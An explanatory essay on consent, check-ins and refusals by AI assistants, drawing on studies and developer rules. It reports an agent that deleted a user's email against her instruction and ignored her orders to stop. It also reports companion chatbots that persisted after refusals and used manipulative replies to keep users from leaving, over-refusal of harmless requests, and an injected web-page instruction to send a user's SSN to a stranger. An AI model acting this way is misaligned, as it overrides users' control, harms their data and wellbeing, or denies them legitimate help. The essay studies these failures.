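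The researchers also recorded when three of the models asked questions without being prompted, in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded less often, in 3% of its sessions compared with Claude's 11%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

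An agent has to ask for permission before it takes the step that needs it, however far into the task that step is. If it learns late which file to use, it can redo its work. But if it asks only after permanently deleting a file, the user's answer can neither authorise the deletion nor undo it.

The experiment also supplied facts that had been true from the start, so it can't show whether an agent would notice that a user had changed their mind. Models rarely noticed this in the tests of conflicting messages.

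### One long task from start to finish

A user asks an assistant to work out what their newly fitted kitchen cost. The assistant can read the user's email and files, and the job will take several hundred steps. It should begin by asking what the total is for, since the answer affects almost everything that follows. The user says it is for their own records, and the assistant starts copying receipts into a spreadsheet.

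The assistant doesn't need to ask again before opening the next email or adding the next row. The passage of time alone isn't a good reason to check in either, because of approval fatigue. The table lists five later moments when something relevant changes.

| What happens | What has changed | A suitable check-in |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant finds 600 duplicate photographs from the builder, filling up the mailbox | A larger effect: deleting files goes beyond adding up costs | "I found 600 duplicate photos. Shall I delete them or leave them?" |
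| Some receipts are missing, but bank statements in another folder would show the payments | New data: the statements also show medical bills | "May I search your bank statements for payments to these four firms?" |
| The user says, "Send it to Tom," meaning the builder | A new audience: the spreadsheet includes rival quotes and complaints about Tom's work | "It includes your notes on Tom's work. Shall I take those out first?" |
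| The user's replies shrink from "great, thanks!" to "ok" | A cooler tone | "I can stop here with a rough total, or keep looking for the last few receipts. Which would you prefer?" |
| The user mentions that the buyers of the house want to see the figures | A changed goal: the private record is now part of a sale | "Should I make a separate version for the buyers?" |

In the first two cases, the assistant came up with the new step, so it needs a yes under the ask-or-act rule. It can carry on with the receipts while it waits. In the third, the user has asked for the spreadsheet to go to Tom, so asking whether they really want to send it would only annoy them. The check-in is about anything in the spreadsheet they may have forgotten.

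A cooler tone is the hardest sign to judge. Suppose one user in ten has become unwilling to continue the task, and that 60% of unwilling users turn curt, as do 20% of willing ones. A curt user then has a 25% chance of being unwilling. That is too low to justify abandoning the task, but the assistant should ask about more of the steps before taking them. If a question counts as a loss of 1 unit, the threshold for asking about a step falls from 10 units of possible harm to 4.

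When a user's tone becomes cooler, the best question is whether they would like to stop or continue, because it lets them end the task without having to complain. "Are you still happy with this?" invites a polite yes, and telling users that they seem annoyed may well annoy them. If they choose to continue, the assistant should take them at their word and not ask again just because the next reply is also short.

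The changed goal reopens decisions the user has already made. They may have agreed to include every disputed payment when the spreadsheet was for their own use, but buyers could take those entries as signs of shoddy work. The assistant may be 80% through the original job, but it has barely started the new one, so this is again an early and valuable time to ask about the goal. It should get an answer before copying hundreds of entries into a version for the buyers.

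At each of these points, the assistant should record what it is relying on before it acts. If it searches the bank statements because the user said "get it all in there", the record should quote those words. If it waits until the end to explain why it acted, it might cite the user's later thanks instead, much as readers of Kim and Mike's story looked back to stronger signals than the ones that had first convinced them.

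In the final review, the assistant can then show each important step next to the words that prompted it. The user may realize only then that by "get it all in there" they meant the receipts, and that they never wanted the assistant to look at their bank statements. The assistant can't undo having read them, but it can delete what it copied and ask whether bank statements should be a hard limit next time.

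## Stopping when the user says no

When a user types "stop", an assistant has nothing to infer, whereas indirect refusals can take some skill to read. Assistants have still carried on after plain refusals, for several different reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can run on their own computers and instruct from their phones. The first job its website advertises is clearing the user's inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, gave it access to her email.

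Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account on his blog. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox she called her toy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Compaction happens when a long session reaches the limit of how much text the model can process at once. The agent's software then replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and the model continues from that. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote.

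The agent then began deleting her mail. Willison describes a screenshot in which a comment in one of its commands proposes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands.

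Meta's safety director wrote of her OpenClaw agent, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the Mac mini hosting it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended all the agent's processes there.

Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "attempted to delete" emails. The commands in the screenshot refer to the trash, and mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover some of the emails.

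Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. If her explanation is right, those weeks were poor evidence of what would happen in her real inbox, because the test inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that erased the rule.

Yue was not certain of the cause, however. When someone suggested that the agent might have been following other instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed one.

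Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued. Yue's three orders to stop were new, so the agent could not have lost them when it compressed the earlier conversation.

### Why "stop" may not stop an agent

OpenClaw has a list of phrases that abort the agent's work when a user sends one as a separate message. The day after Yue's post, the developers prepared a test version with a longer list. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), they added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and stop words in several other languages. They also made the software accept punctuation after a phrase. The list in OpenClaw's current help pages includes all three of Yue's orders.

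The release notes don't mention Yue, but the timing and wording suggest that the developers were responding to her case. If so, the software had probably treated at least some of her orders as ordinary messages, which may have no effect until the agent finishes what it is doing.

Even the longer list works only if the phrase is the whole message. "Stop, those are my tax records" would not match, although people commonly give a reason when they refuse. The developers need some restriction, since an agent shouldn't abandon its work because a user mentions a bus stop. But the software could pause the work whenever a message might be a refusal, let the model read the message, and resume if it wasn't a refusal.

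Under error management theory, how readily an agent should pause depends on the relative harm of pausing needlessly and of continuing when the user means stop. If a needless pause counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongly deleted email as 500, the agent should pause when there is more than a 0.2% chance that the user means stop. For a wrongly archived email, which counts as 5, the threshold is about 17%. Pausing only in response to a list of exact phrases is far too strict when an agent is deleting email.

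Speed matters too. An agent that deletes two messages a second would delete 360 in the three minutes between Yue's first question and her last order.

### Companion apps that persist after a refusal

Users of companion chatbots describe a similar experience in conversation. For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, researchers collected 154,315 Replika reviews written between 2017 and 2023 on the US Google Play store. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept 35,105 with a negative tone. They then used GPT-3.5 to pick out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot, checked these by hand, and kept 800.

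In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), users described advances that persisted despite their discomfort or refusal. In 85 reviews, which may overlap with the 177, users said that the app's controls had failed. They had typed stop phrases, voted down its messages, or chosen a relationship such as "friend" or "brother", but the advances continued. One user complained that this happened "regardless of how often I downvote".

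The 177 reviews make up 22.1% of the complaints but about 0.1% of all the reviews the researchers collected. Harassment complaints of every kind together never exceeded 2.97% of a month's reviews. None of these percentages gives the rate among users, because most people never write a review and those who do may be unusually upset or pleased.

The study may also have missed some cases of persistence. Of the 800 complaints, 317 had too little detail to tell what had happened. Of the other 483, 37% described persistence. The researchers had no transcripts, so they couldn't check what users had typed or how the chatbot had replied.

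The complaints surged in late 2022, when Replika's developers let its characters send erotic selfies, and fell after the developers restricted sexual features, which suggests that the company's decisions affected the number of complaints. News coverage may have contributed to the pattern by prompting people to write reviews. In 93 reviews, users also complained that the chatbot started romantic or sexual conversations and then asked them to pay to continue.

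For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one woman's companion made a conversation about dinner sexual, she told it to stop. It apologised, then did it again. Another woman told hers that she disliked how it steered conversations towards sex. It replied that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature.

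Some companions also made it hard to leave. When the first woman wanted to break up, her AI companion threatened suicide, which frightened her and discouraged her from trying another AI relationship. An app user had based this character on a fictional man with a mental illness, so the threat may have come partly from the role. Another participant was about to delete Replika after an exam when its farewell made her doubt her decision. A third said that quarrels with her companion used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay to make peace.

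Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to hold on to their users. Their interviews show that such exchanges happen and how they affect people, but a sample of 16 volunteers can't show how common they are. The researchers approached some participants because they had posted about their relationships online, and such people may differ from casual users. The interviews also can't establish what the companies intended, since a model might learn from romantic fiction to plead with a departing lover without any developer asking for it.

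### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Someone who says goodbye is no longer willing to continue the conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a scripted farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each was emotionally manipulative.

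| App | Manipulative replies | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. The abstract gives 43% and calls the farewells "real", although no real user was leaving. Four exchanges with a new companion may also not reliably show how it treats someone who has used it for a year.

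The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Only about 3% of the manipulative replies carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. Almost all the others responded to the goodbye, so failing to recognise it was rarely the problem. The record of Flourish, a wellness app that had no advertising or paid extras at the time, shows that a companion app can accept a goodbye, but one example isn't enough to establish that its business model was the reason.

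De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 adults sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies. They could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
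| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. Curiosity and anger helped explain the effect, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of these, the person said again that they were leaving, and many were polite about it.

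A chatbot rewarded for engagement would learn to use these tactics, since even a repeated refusal counts as another message. The study doesn't show that any of the companies trained its chatbot this way.

The experimenters had told participants to say goodbye and wait for the reply, so they hadn't decided to leave on their own. Someone who needed to leave might have closed the app. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that relies on these tactics may lose users in the long run.

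### Four causes of failure

These cases look alike to a user, who says no and sees the assistant continue. They probably have different causes.

| Cause | Possible example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't recognise the no | OpenClaw treats "Do not do that" as ordinary conversation | Pause whenever a message might be a refusal |
| It doesn't remember the no | Compaction removes Yue's rule about waiting | Store limits outside the conversation |
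| Another aim outweighs the no | A companion answers a goodbye with a plea to stay | Change the instructions or rewards behind that aim |
| The no isn't connected to a working stop | A Replika user votes a message down and the advances continue | Give users a control that acts on the running program |

Yue's case may have combined three of these. Her rule disappeared from the conversation, the software apparently didn't recognise her orders, and she had no working control on her phone.

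A rule about waiting is easy to lose in a summary because the user may state it only once, while every command the agent runs is a reminder of the task. The summary might keep the goal of clearing the inbox but leave out the rule about waiting.

Windows Central reports that Yue's agent later acknowledged breaking her instruction, apologised, and said it had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule should be safer than one buried in a long chat, if the software shows it to the model again after each compaction. But the model could still misread the rule or give it too little weight. Having the email software reject any deletion without a recorded approval would be safer, because that would work even if the rule were no longer in the model's context.

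Downvotes may have failed to stop Replika's unwanted advances because they were feedback for the chatbot rather than an order to stop. The review study cites research finding that Replika's main users are young men, who are more likely than others to start offensive exchanges with chatbots. A company that trains its chatbot on the average user's reactions could end up with one that makes advances other people don't want, and one person's downvotes would have little effect on it.

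Developers can often find out why an assistant breaks a user's limits by asking it to state them late in a long session. If it can't, the problem is memory. If it states them correctly and then breaks them, it either fails to recognize that they apply or is putting another goal first. If it reports that it has stopped but files are still being deleted, the stop command isn't reaching the program that deletes them.

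### Withdrawing permission from several agents

Ending the processes on one computer stopped Yue's agent, but it might not stop a system with parts in several places. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes agents whose underlying model, plug-ins, memory and sub-agents come from different parties. The person in charge may see only the final result, and another organisation may control the logs. The survey argues that human oversight works only if that person has the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow.

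Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear an inbox. The assistant starts a sub-agent to sort receipts, gives an outside service access to the mailbox so it can cancel subscriptions, and schedules a clean-up for every night. The user then says stop. If the assistant ends only its own work, the sub-agent may continue and the outside service will still have access to the mailbox. The nightly clean-up hasn't started yet, but it will run at midnight unless someone cancels it.

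OpenClaw's "/stop" command handles part of this problem. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, it ends the current run, clears queued follow-up messages and stops any sub-agents that the run started. The reply includes the number of sub-agents stopped, so a user who knows that five were running can tell whether all five stopped. An outside service with its own key would still need a separate instruction to stop.

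The more parts a system has, the more likely one is to miss a stop message. If each part independently receives and acts on the message 99% of the time, the chance that all *n* parts stop is 0.99^*n*. With 20 parts, that is about 82%, so in nearly one case in five at least one part keeps running.

Developers can reduce this risk by making permissions expire. The assistant could give each part permission for one minute at a time, and the part would have to stop unless the assistant renewed it. A part that missed the stop message would then stop when its minute ran out. This resembles affirmative consent, because each part needs ongoing permission.

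The drawbacks are frequent renewals and a short delay. At two deletions a second, a part could still delete 120 messages in its last minute. Before each permanent deletion, it should therefore check a central record to confirm that the permission still stands. If it can't reach the record, it should not delete anything.

No permission system can retrieve information that has already been shared. If the outside service has copied the user's contacts, cancelling its key prevents further access but doesn't delete the copy. The assistant can ask the service to delete it, but should tell the user if it can't confirm the deletion.

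When a stop fails in such a system, the companies involved may blame each other. Crawford warns of "accountability laundering", in which companies avoid responsibility by saying the algorithm did it. She wants audits that trace an agent's actions from end to end and identify who was responsible. For a failed stop, the audit should show when the user's order to stop arrived, which parts of the system received it and what each part did next.

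### What to do after a no

The same evidence suggests a procedure for an assistant whose user objects during a task:

1. Halt everything the objection might cover, including sub-agents and scheduled work, before writing a reply.
2. Tell the user what it has done and what it can't reverse.
3. Undo what it can, if the user wants that.
4. Record the limit where later sessions and other agents will find it.
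5. Do not ask for the same thing again in other words.

Suppose the assistant is moving newsletters to the trash when the user writes, "no, my accountant needs some of those". It should stop moving them and reply, "I've stopped. I moved 212 newsletters to the trash and permanently deleted none. Shall I put them back?" The number should come from the mail program's log, because the model's memory of a long session may be incomplete. In her first message, Yue asked what the agent was doing, and an answer like this might have helped her decide what to do next.

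Occasionally an immediate halt would do more damage than a brief delay. If the assistant is halfway through moving a file between disks, it may need a second to finish to avoid corrupting it. It should then leave the remaining files where they are. This exception doesn't allow it to finish a batch of deletions because it was nearly done.

The assistant should usually ask before undoing anything. A user who has just written "don't do anything" may be alarmed to see hundreds of messages moving again, even back to where they were. They may also want to inspect the damage first or keep some of the changes. If they have already said "put those back", the assistant should restore the messages at once.

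A recorded limit should cover the result the user objected to, not just the method. If the user says no to deleting some newsletters, the assistant also shouldn't move them to a folder that empties automatically after a week. But the refusal doesn't cover unrelated work, so the assistant can still sort receipts if the user wants it to continue. When the scope of a refusal is unclear, the assistant should leave the items in doubt alone and ask one question about them.

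A refusal, unlike permission to delete, should normally stand until the user withdraws it. If the assistant follows an outdated refusal, the user may only have to change a setting or do a small task by hand. The user should be able to see the limits the assistant has recorded, because it may have recorded "never" when they meant "not today".

An assistant can ask again without repeating the question. It might mention every morning how full the mailbox is, or describe the deletion as a "quick tidy". Both put pressure on a user who has already answered. But if the mail provider announces that it will start rejecting messages on Friday, that is new information, and the assistant should pass it on once and leave the user to decide whether to reconsider.

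The plain reply from the goodbye experiment is a good model for conversation. It wished the user a calm and peaceful day, asked no question, and didn't suggest that anything was left to discuss. An assistant may add something the user needs to know before leaving, such as that an email they think they have sent is still a draft. If a goodbye suggests that the user may be about to harm themselves, the assistant should respond to the danger and offer help. The user's safety is a reason to keep talking, whereas "before you go, I want to say one more thing" mainly keeps the conversation going.

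## Refusing or clarifying: what developers' rules say and what assistants do

Assistants sometimes have to say no as well. When a request is unclear or worrying, an assistant can ask what the user means, guess and carry on, or decline. Developers publish rules for this choice, which show how much they expect an assistant to ask and how much they let it infer.

### When to ask, assume or decline

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. Rules that nobody can override come first, then OpenAI's messages to the model, then instructions from the companies that build apps on it, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. The first version, published in May 2024, already listed assuming good intentions and asking clarifying questions "when necessary" as default behaviours.

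OpenAI has revised the October 2025 edition at least twice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe additions on teenagers, false premises and the assistant's capabilities and limits, along with unspecified small edits. They mention no change to the rules on asking or refusing, so the October rules probably still apply.

The main rule resembles the ask-or-act rule but is stated without algebra. The assistant should first try to find missing information itself, for example by searching the user's files, and then weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The examples in the table are OpenAI's.

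| Request | What the assistant should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Write a Valentine's card to the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any shared memories | A generic card is little use |
| List popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and say so | The user can easily correct it |
| Give the roster of "the Giants" | Ask which team, unless the assistant remembers that the user follows one | Three well-known teams share the name |
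| Translate code and output nothing else | Choose a sensible reading and go ahead | Another program may be waiting for the result |
| Copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim | Decline, then offer help with the claim | The aim is acceptable but the method isn't |

A further rule applies to actions. The assistant should announce a step that is logically necessary to do what the user asked, but it needn't wait for approval. It should ask before taking a step that goes beyond what the request clearly implies.

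Two rules conflict in one of OpenAI's examples. A user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to show a list before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. But the user explicitly asked for deletion, so deleting is a necessary step that the assistant should be free to take. The example instead follows a rule with higher authority, which limits irreversible side effects.

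Showing the list makes sense, because the assistant has to guess which newsletters the user doesn't read. The second question is harder to justify, because the user has already typed "delete". If the mail program keeps deleted messages for 30 days, the assistant could move the newsletters to the trash and mention the deadline, which would follow the instruction and leave time to correct a mistake.

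Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* distinguishes information an agent can find by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude's constitution, which directly shapes this training, favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

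Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Anthropic offers this as a sign of the training's effect. However, complex tasks give an agent more occasions to ask, and without a version of Claude that lacks the training for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the increase the training caused. The figure also doesn't measure whether the questions were worth asking.

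### The rules beside affirmative consent

Im and colleagues' five properties of affirmative consent provide a way to check these rules.

| Property | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The assistant must not steer the user towards an agenda of its own | Users can block particular actions and choose which tools to enable |
| Informed | A request to confirm a sensitive action should state what information will go to whom | Plan Mode shows users the whole plan before work starts |
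| Revertible | The assistant should prefer reversible steps, and its sub-agents must obey an order to stop | Users can intervene while Claude carries out a plan |
| Specific | The assistant must keep to the agreed scope, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest | Users can let Claude read a calendar but require approval for invitations |
| Unburdensome | The assistant should avoid trivial questions | Claude should not stop at every possible question |

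The first four match closely. OpenAI says that details about a sensitive action help the user give "informed consent". It also requires every scope to have a time limit, after which the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new one. This is stricter than phone app permissions, where one answer can last for years.

The last row is weaker than it looks because Im and colleagues wanted saying no to be easy enough that people don't give in, while the developers' rules are mostly about how many questions an assistant asks. An assistant that asks only one question a day could still make refusing tiresome.

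OpenAI's release notes also describe an agent as authorised to act with the user's "explicit or implicit agreement", whereas the affirmative standard excludes implicit agreement. Relying on implicit agreement is reasonable for steps within a request, but riskier when the assistant decides an important term that the user didn't specify.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. In the approved reply, the assistant proposes non-stop flights, three hotel nights and a total budget of $4,000, then asks whether to go ahead. Checking several guesses with one question saves effort, but the user never mentioned a budget, and someone who skims the plan and types "yes" has authorised $4,000 of spending. Asking the user to state a budget would take a few more seconds and give much better evidence of what they are willing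 to spend.

### Guessing at purpose and at state of mind

OpenAI tells its models that when a request has both acceptable and unacceptable readings, they should assume the acceptable one. If someone types "legal insider trading", the assistant should explain how company insiders may lawfully trade shares. It should also help with a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify it.

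Under the rules about a user's state of mind, by contrast, the assistant should respond to signs that the user may be at risk. In one example, a user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern, points to crisis support and doesn't say where to buy rope. In another, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The assistant should suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or someone they trust.

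Error management theory can account for both rules. If an assistant wrongly suspects someone of a crime, it insults them and withholds help. If it wrongly suspects that someone is suicidal, it usually irritates them a little, but missing a real crisis could contribute to a death. The threshold for concern about suicide should therefore be low.

A low threshold still produces mistakes. Someone who can't pay the rent may be moving out and need to tie a mattress to the roof of a car. That user would see the approved reply as a refusal based on a misreading. The assistant could express the same concern and offer to help if they are moving, without pressing them to prove it.

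Inferences about distress can also change which system the user is talking to. In October 2025, OpenAI described how ChatGPT automatically sent parts of conversations showing signs of acute distress to particular models. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Users may well benefit from the switch, but those who don't ask won't know that the software has inferred something about their mental state.

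### How a harmless request gets refused

Many of the replies that OpenAI marks as violations are refusals of harmless requests. The assistant refuses to translate a question about the legality of cannabis into German, or to turn a user's own alumni directory into a spreadsheet. It also refuses to calculate the volume of a "spherical bomb" for someone who has shown no sign of wanting to build one. Each of these requests resembles a dangerous request in some way.

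Inferring a harmful purpose from the word "bomb" is similar to the mistake Muehlenhard and colleagues describe in people who take going home with someone as agreement to sex. Nearly everyone who wants help building a bomb will use the word, but so will many more people who are doing homework, writing thrillers or asking about the news. The word makes a harmful purpose somewhat more likely, but still very unlikely.

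Suppose that one in 1,000 requests containing an alarming word has a harmful purpose, and that a filter refuses 90% of the harmful requests and only 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses nine of the ten harmful ones and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its refusals are correct.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. At the rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's automated check, the full check would wrongly block fewer than one of 200 harmless actions on average, while its stricter first stage alone would block 17. These rates are for computer commands, and refusals in conversation may be more or less common.

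Developers treat unnecessary refusals as a defect. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then a ChatGPT model, "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing. The announcement didn't include rates from before or after the update, so we can't tell from it how common the problem was or how much of it remained.

An over-refusal also gives the user little information about what went wrong. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet and gets "I can't do that" may not know whether the assistant objected to the phone numbers, failed to open the file, or lacks the feature. Some users will rephrase the request until it works. Others will conclude that the task is forbidden, and the company may never hear about them.

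### Safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI's models usually answered a forbidden request with a short refusal. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to prefer a "safe completion" in most cases, in which the assistant briefly explains why it can't answer in full, then provides as much of the answer as it safely can. For example, a user who asks for an explicit story about two people on a train should get a romantic one without the explicit details, and the assistant should say that it left them out.

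An assistant choosing between answering and refusing needs a good idea of what the user intends. When it writes a safe completion instead, it mainly needs to know which details would help someone do harm, and those are the same whoever is asking.

Some arithmetic shows why a middle option helps. Let *q* be the chance that the user has a harmful purpose, *B* the benefit of a full answer to an honest user, and *H* the harm it does if the user is dishonest. A safe completion keeps a share *b* of the benefit and a share *h* of the harm. Refusing counts as zero. The other two options are worth:

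- full answer: (1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*
- safe completion: (1 − *q*)*bB* − *qhH*

Suppose *B* is 10 and *H* is 1,000, and that a safe completion keeps 70% of the benefit but only 5% of the harm.

| Chance of a harmful purpose | Full answer | Safe completion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.99 | 6.94 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.1 | 6.43 | 0 |
| 10% | −91 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 50% | −495 | −21.5 | 0 |

An assistant that can only answer in full or refuse should start refusing when the chance of harm reaches about 1%, even though 99 in 100 of the people it turns away at that point are honest. With safe completions, it can keep giving partial help until the chance reaches about 12%. Horvitz's LookOut also gave partial help when it showed a likely week instead of guessing the day.

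The advantage depends on separating the useful part of an answer from the harmful part, which is easy for a love story but hard for some chemistry questions. If even a general outline would help someone make a biological weapon, *hH* is still enormous, and the assistant should refuse at very low values of *q*. OpenAI accordingly bans detailed instructions for such weapons in any context.

Stated intent also matters. OpenAI wants the assistant to give the volume of a one-metre-radius bomb to someone who simply asks for it, but to refuse someone who says they need the number to buy enough explosives. The answer is about 4.2 cubic metres either way, and the formula is in school textbooks. OpenAI's reason is that helping after a person has declared an illegal purpose would implicitly endorse it. The refusal is a weak safeguard, since the user can start a new chat and leave out the purpose, but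 it makes more sense as a rule of conduct. A shopkeeper might similarly refuse to sell a kitchen knife to a customer who has just threatened someone.

In its September 2025 release notes, OpenAI said it expected the change to make its models "more helpful and transparent". The transparency depends on the brief explanation. If an assistant writes a milder story than the user wanted without saying so, the user may think it is just bad at writing romance. When an assistant is acting on files or accounts, it may need to get the user's approval for a substitute action as well as explain it.

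### Asking about purpose

An assistant that is unsure why someone wants something could ask them, but OpenAI forbids this when the answer would decide whether the assistant helps. If a user asks about the volume of a bomb, for example, replying "do you intend to actually build the bomb?" is a violation, and so is refusing outright.

The rule has no stated reason, but the obvious one is that people can lie. Suppose again that 1% of the people making a certain request have a harmful purpose. If asked, 95% of those people would give an innocent explanation, and so would all the honest users. After hearing an innocent explanation, the assistant should lower its estimate that the user has a harmful purpose from 1% to about 0.95%. That will rarely change what it does, so asking is almost useless.

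Honest users can also take a clarifying question as an accusation, for example when an assistant asks whether they plan to build a bomb. Similarly, some people in Edwards and colleagues' study felt that being asked for consent implied distrust. A refusal can offend too, and it gives honest users no chance to explain. If the assistant would otherwise refuse, asking a question allows some of them to get help. But practised liars get help too, and people who explain themselves badly are still refused.

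OpenAI does let assistants ask about a user's purpose when the answer won't change the decision to refuse. If a user asks for a mayor's personal phone number, the assistant should decline, and may then ask why they want to get in touch so that it can suggest an official channel. The assistant won't reveal the number whatever the reason, so the user gains nothing by lying.

It also allows questions about intent when the danger is to the user. In one example, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with an instruction to search their email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward the results to a stranger. The assistant should ask whether the user wants this or whether the instruction came from the web page. The user has every reason to tell the truth, since the data is theirs.

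Asking about intent is therefore most useful when the user benefits from answering honestly. Users normally do when an assistant asks about their own boundaries, but often don't when it asks whether they plan to hurt someone else. Consent research supports asking the first kind of question but offers much less support for the second, because the person whose consent matters isn't in the conversation.

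Users can still volunteer a purpose. If someone says they run a small shop, OpenAI wants its assistant to describe common shoplifting methods without giving detailed instructions. It wants the assistant to refuse requests for tips on getting away with shoplifting. OpenAI acknowledges that shoplifters could misuse the first answer, which it calls "not ideal". One drawback is that people who know how to frame a request get more help than people who don't. An assistant could reduce this advantage by naming the kinds of help it can give, such as telling someone who asks about shoplifting that it can explain how shops prevent theft. The user could then choose without having to defend themselves.

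### Too much and too little on Character.AI

Role-play apps face two opposite complaints about the same behaviour. Character.AI lets people create and share chatbots with a name, personality and opening message. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected descriptions of 5.76 million of these chatbots and analysed 2,468 of them, including the 1,468 most popular. They also read 2,078 posts from Reddit communities about the platform.

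Many users wanted romantic or intimate role-play, often with a dominant male character in a story that put the user in the weaker position. A substantial number of the intimate descriptions included violence or unequal power. Some users thought the chatbots took the sex or violence too far, while many others thought they didn't go far enough. In their posts, users disagreed about whether the platform, the character's creator or the user was responsible for unwanted replies.

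"Some" and "many" can't be converted into rates. People who post on Reddit may be unusually keen or annoyed, and 830 of the posts came from a search for discussions of chatbot addiction. The character descriptions show what creators wanted, which may differ from what the chatbots wrote. Still, the study is good evidence that both kinds of complaint exist on one platform.

Tightening Character.AI's filter for everyone would probably reduce complaints about unwanted sexual content and increase complaints about blocked content. Suppose 30 of 100 adult users want no sexual content and 70 want some. Any single setting would fail at least 30 of them. Asking each user once, before the story starts, could satisfy nearly all 100, as long as the company permits the content and the software applies their answers.

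A user's choice of character is a poor substitute for that question. Someone who picks a possessive mafia boss probably wants menace in the story, but may not want sex. In Landwehr and colleagues' terms, the character is a global cue, and what the user writes in the scene is a specific one. Specific cues can be ambiguous too, because a heroine's "leave me alone" may be part of the plot. People who practise BDSM solve this with safewords, and a role-play app could give users a command that always expresses their own wishes rather than their character's.

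Keyword filters do not solve the problem, because they can stop a novelist's villain from swearing and still miss far worse content. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI blocked some slurs and profanity when people created characters, yet they found a chatbot whose description called it a paedophile. It was still there several months after they reported it.

Some limits shouldn't depend on what the user wants. A chatbot should refuse sexual role-play with a 15-year-old even if the 15-year-old is willing. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from the platform.

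### Whose limit is it?

Users set their own boundaries. A developer's limit is a rule set by the company that makes the model or by another company that builds an app on it. An assistant may refuse the same request for either reason, but what the user can do about the refusal depends on the reason.

| | User's boundary | Developer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can lift it | The user, at any time | Only the company that set it |
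| Example from the inbox | "Never delete my sister's mail" | The app doesn't allow mass mailings |
| Example from role-play | No sexual scenes in this story | No explicit scenes for anyone |
| What the assistant could say | "You asked me to keep your sister's mail, so I left it out." | "This app doesn't allow mass mailings. You could use a newsletter service." |

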